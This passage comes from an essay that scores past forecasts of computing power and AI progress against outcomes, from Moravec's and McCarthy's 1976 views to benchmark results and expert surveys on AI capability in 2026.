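Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, separated the effects of faster hardware, better methods and more data on a small scale in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 Years Ago and 33 Years from Now* (2022). He rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days for the original on a workstation. He then applied modern methods without enlarging the network or the dataset, and the error rate fell from about 4.1% to 1.6%. Adding more data lowered it to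 about 1.3%, and he thought that reducing it much further would take a larger network.

McCarthy could have cited the first of these improvements as support for his view, since the ideas alone removed 60% of the errors. But Karpathy found the right combination of ideas by running many quick trials, which would have been very slow in 1989. Moravec had made the same point about his robot vehicle.

The performance of larger models depends heavily on how much data they are trained on. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind built Chinchilla, a language model a quarter the size of the company's earlier Gopher but trained on more than four times as much text. The two took about the same amount of computing to train, yet Chinchilla did better on most tests. Developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on.

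Ho and colleagues concluded in their 2024 study that increased computing had contributed even more than better methods to the overall progress of language models. The two may be impossible to separate cleanly. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested many of the improvements individually on small models and could explain only a small part of the total gain. Much of the rest came from the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing. Because such an idea helps little on a small computer, researchers who had only small computers would have had little reason to adopt it, even if somebody had thought of it.

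### What AI could do by late 2026

Whether machines have now reached human level depends on the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on the standard set-up. With a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays in the model's input, it scored 99.9%.

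The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between companies, and it did not claim that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The difference between the two scores came from the software around the model, not from a larger or better-trained model, so even a finished model's abilities can depend a good deal on how people use it.

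METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, that length was about three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer times.

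Those are large improvements, but a 50% success rate would be poor for an employee. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that are easy to check, while much office work has neither.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, disputed in September 2026 that Astra was AGI. For years he has argued that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training and that AI also needs other methods, so his objection is not about a lack of computing power. The Dreyfus brothers raised a similar worry about generalisation in 1988. More computing has removed many of the specific failures Marcus pointed to, but it is still unclear whether some will always remain.

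In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. Its demanding definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrived by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

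These dates are later than many people in AI companies expect, and the institute has noted that its median expert seems to underestimate progress on tests. The strict definition explains part of the difference, since a machine could do most people's intellectual work and still not meet the definition because of one occupation.

### How the forecasts turned out

The hardware forecasts are the easiest to score.

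| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976: a computer as powerful as the brain, for about $1 million | About 1986 | Supercomputers reached 10¹² in 1997 and 10¹³ in 2002, for far more money |
| Waltz, 1988: 10¹⁸ operations per second for $20 million | 2012 | 2022 at any price, in 64-bit arithmetic |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10¹⁴ on the fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10¹⁷ on the fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
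| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ on a $1,000 computer | 2020s | 2018–2025, for somewhat more than $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2000: 2 × 10¹⁶ on a $1,000 computer | About 2020 | Still out of reach for a $2,000 card in 2025 |

Bostrom and Moravec, in his later work, made very accurate forecasts. Bostrom's second date was right even though it was further ahead than he trusted Moore's law to hold. The others were wrong because they assumed that prices would fall faster than they had in the past. In each of their forecasts, the error in T mattered more than any error in the estimate of the brain's power.

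Moravec was less accurate about how AI would use the hardware. Companies have spent far more than the hundreds of millions of dollars he thought nobody would pay, instead of waiting for $1,000 computers. He also expected AI to advance mainly through robots, starting with vision and movement, but the most capable systems of 2026 learned mainly from text and run in data centres.

His central claim, that AI would advance once its researchers had enough computing power, holds up much better. Supercomputers passed his figure for the brain in 2005 with no visible effect on AI, but AI researchers were not using them. Chips of that power became common in AI laboratories after 2017, and language models that could hold a conversation, write programs and pass professional examinations followed within six years. That timing fits his argument but may do little to support his figure of 10¹⁴, since training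 those models took thousands of such chips working together for months.

Bostrom and Kurzweil both expected the software to come from studying the brain, but so far it hasn't done so in the way they imagined. Designers of neural networks took a general idea from neurons decades ago, but they did not scan brains and copy what they found. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating a brain.

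McCarthy was right that ideas were missing in 1976. Moravec's "known brute force solutions" did not include the transformer, and nobody then knew a practical way to train deep networks. The requirement also fell as methods improved, as McCarthy had predicted. But the ideas that worked needed enormous amounts of computing, which he did not expect. No one has refuted his stronger claim, that the computers of his day were already fast enough, but nothing since has made it more likely. At one halving every eight months, a requirement of 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 20 years to fall to the million that a PDP-10 could perform, and the measured halvings apply to training a model rather than running it.

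Vinge's forecast of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 could still come true, since more than three years of that period remain after November 2026. Astra and its rivals exceed nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but they do not meet his description of a mind that is awake and surpasses people in general. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ is roughly correct, Vinge was right that hardware would have to go well beyond the brain's estimated power before the software worked. By 2018 the fastest supercomputer was a hundred times as powerful as that estimate, but the best language models could barely keep a story consistent for a few paragraphs.
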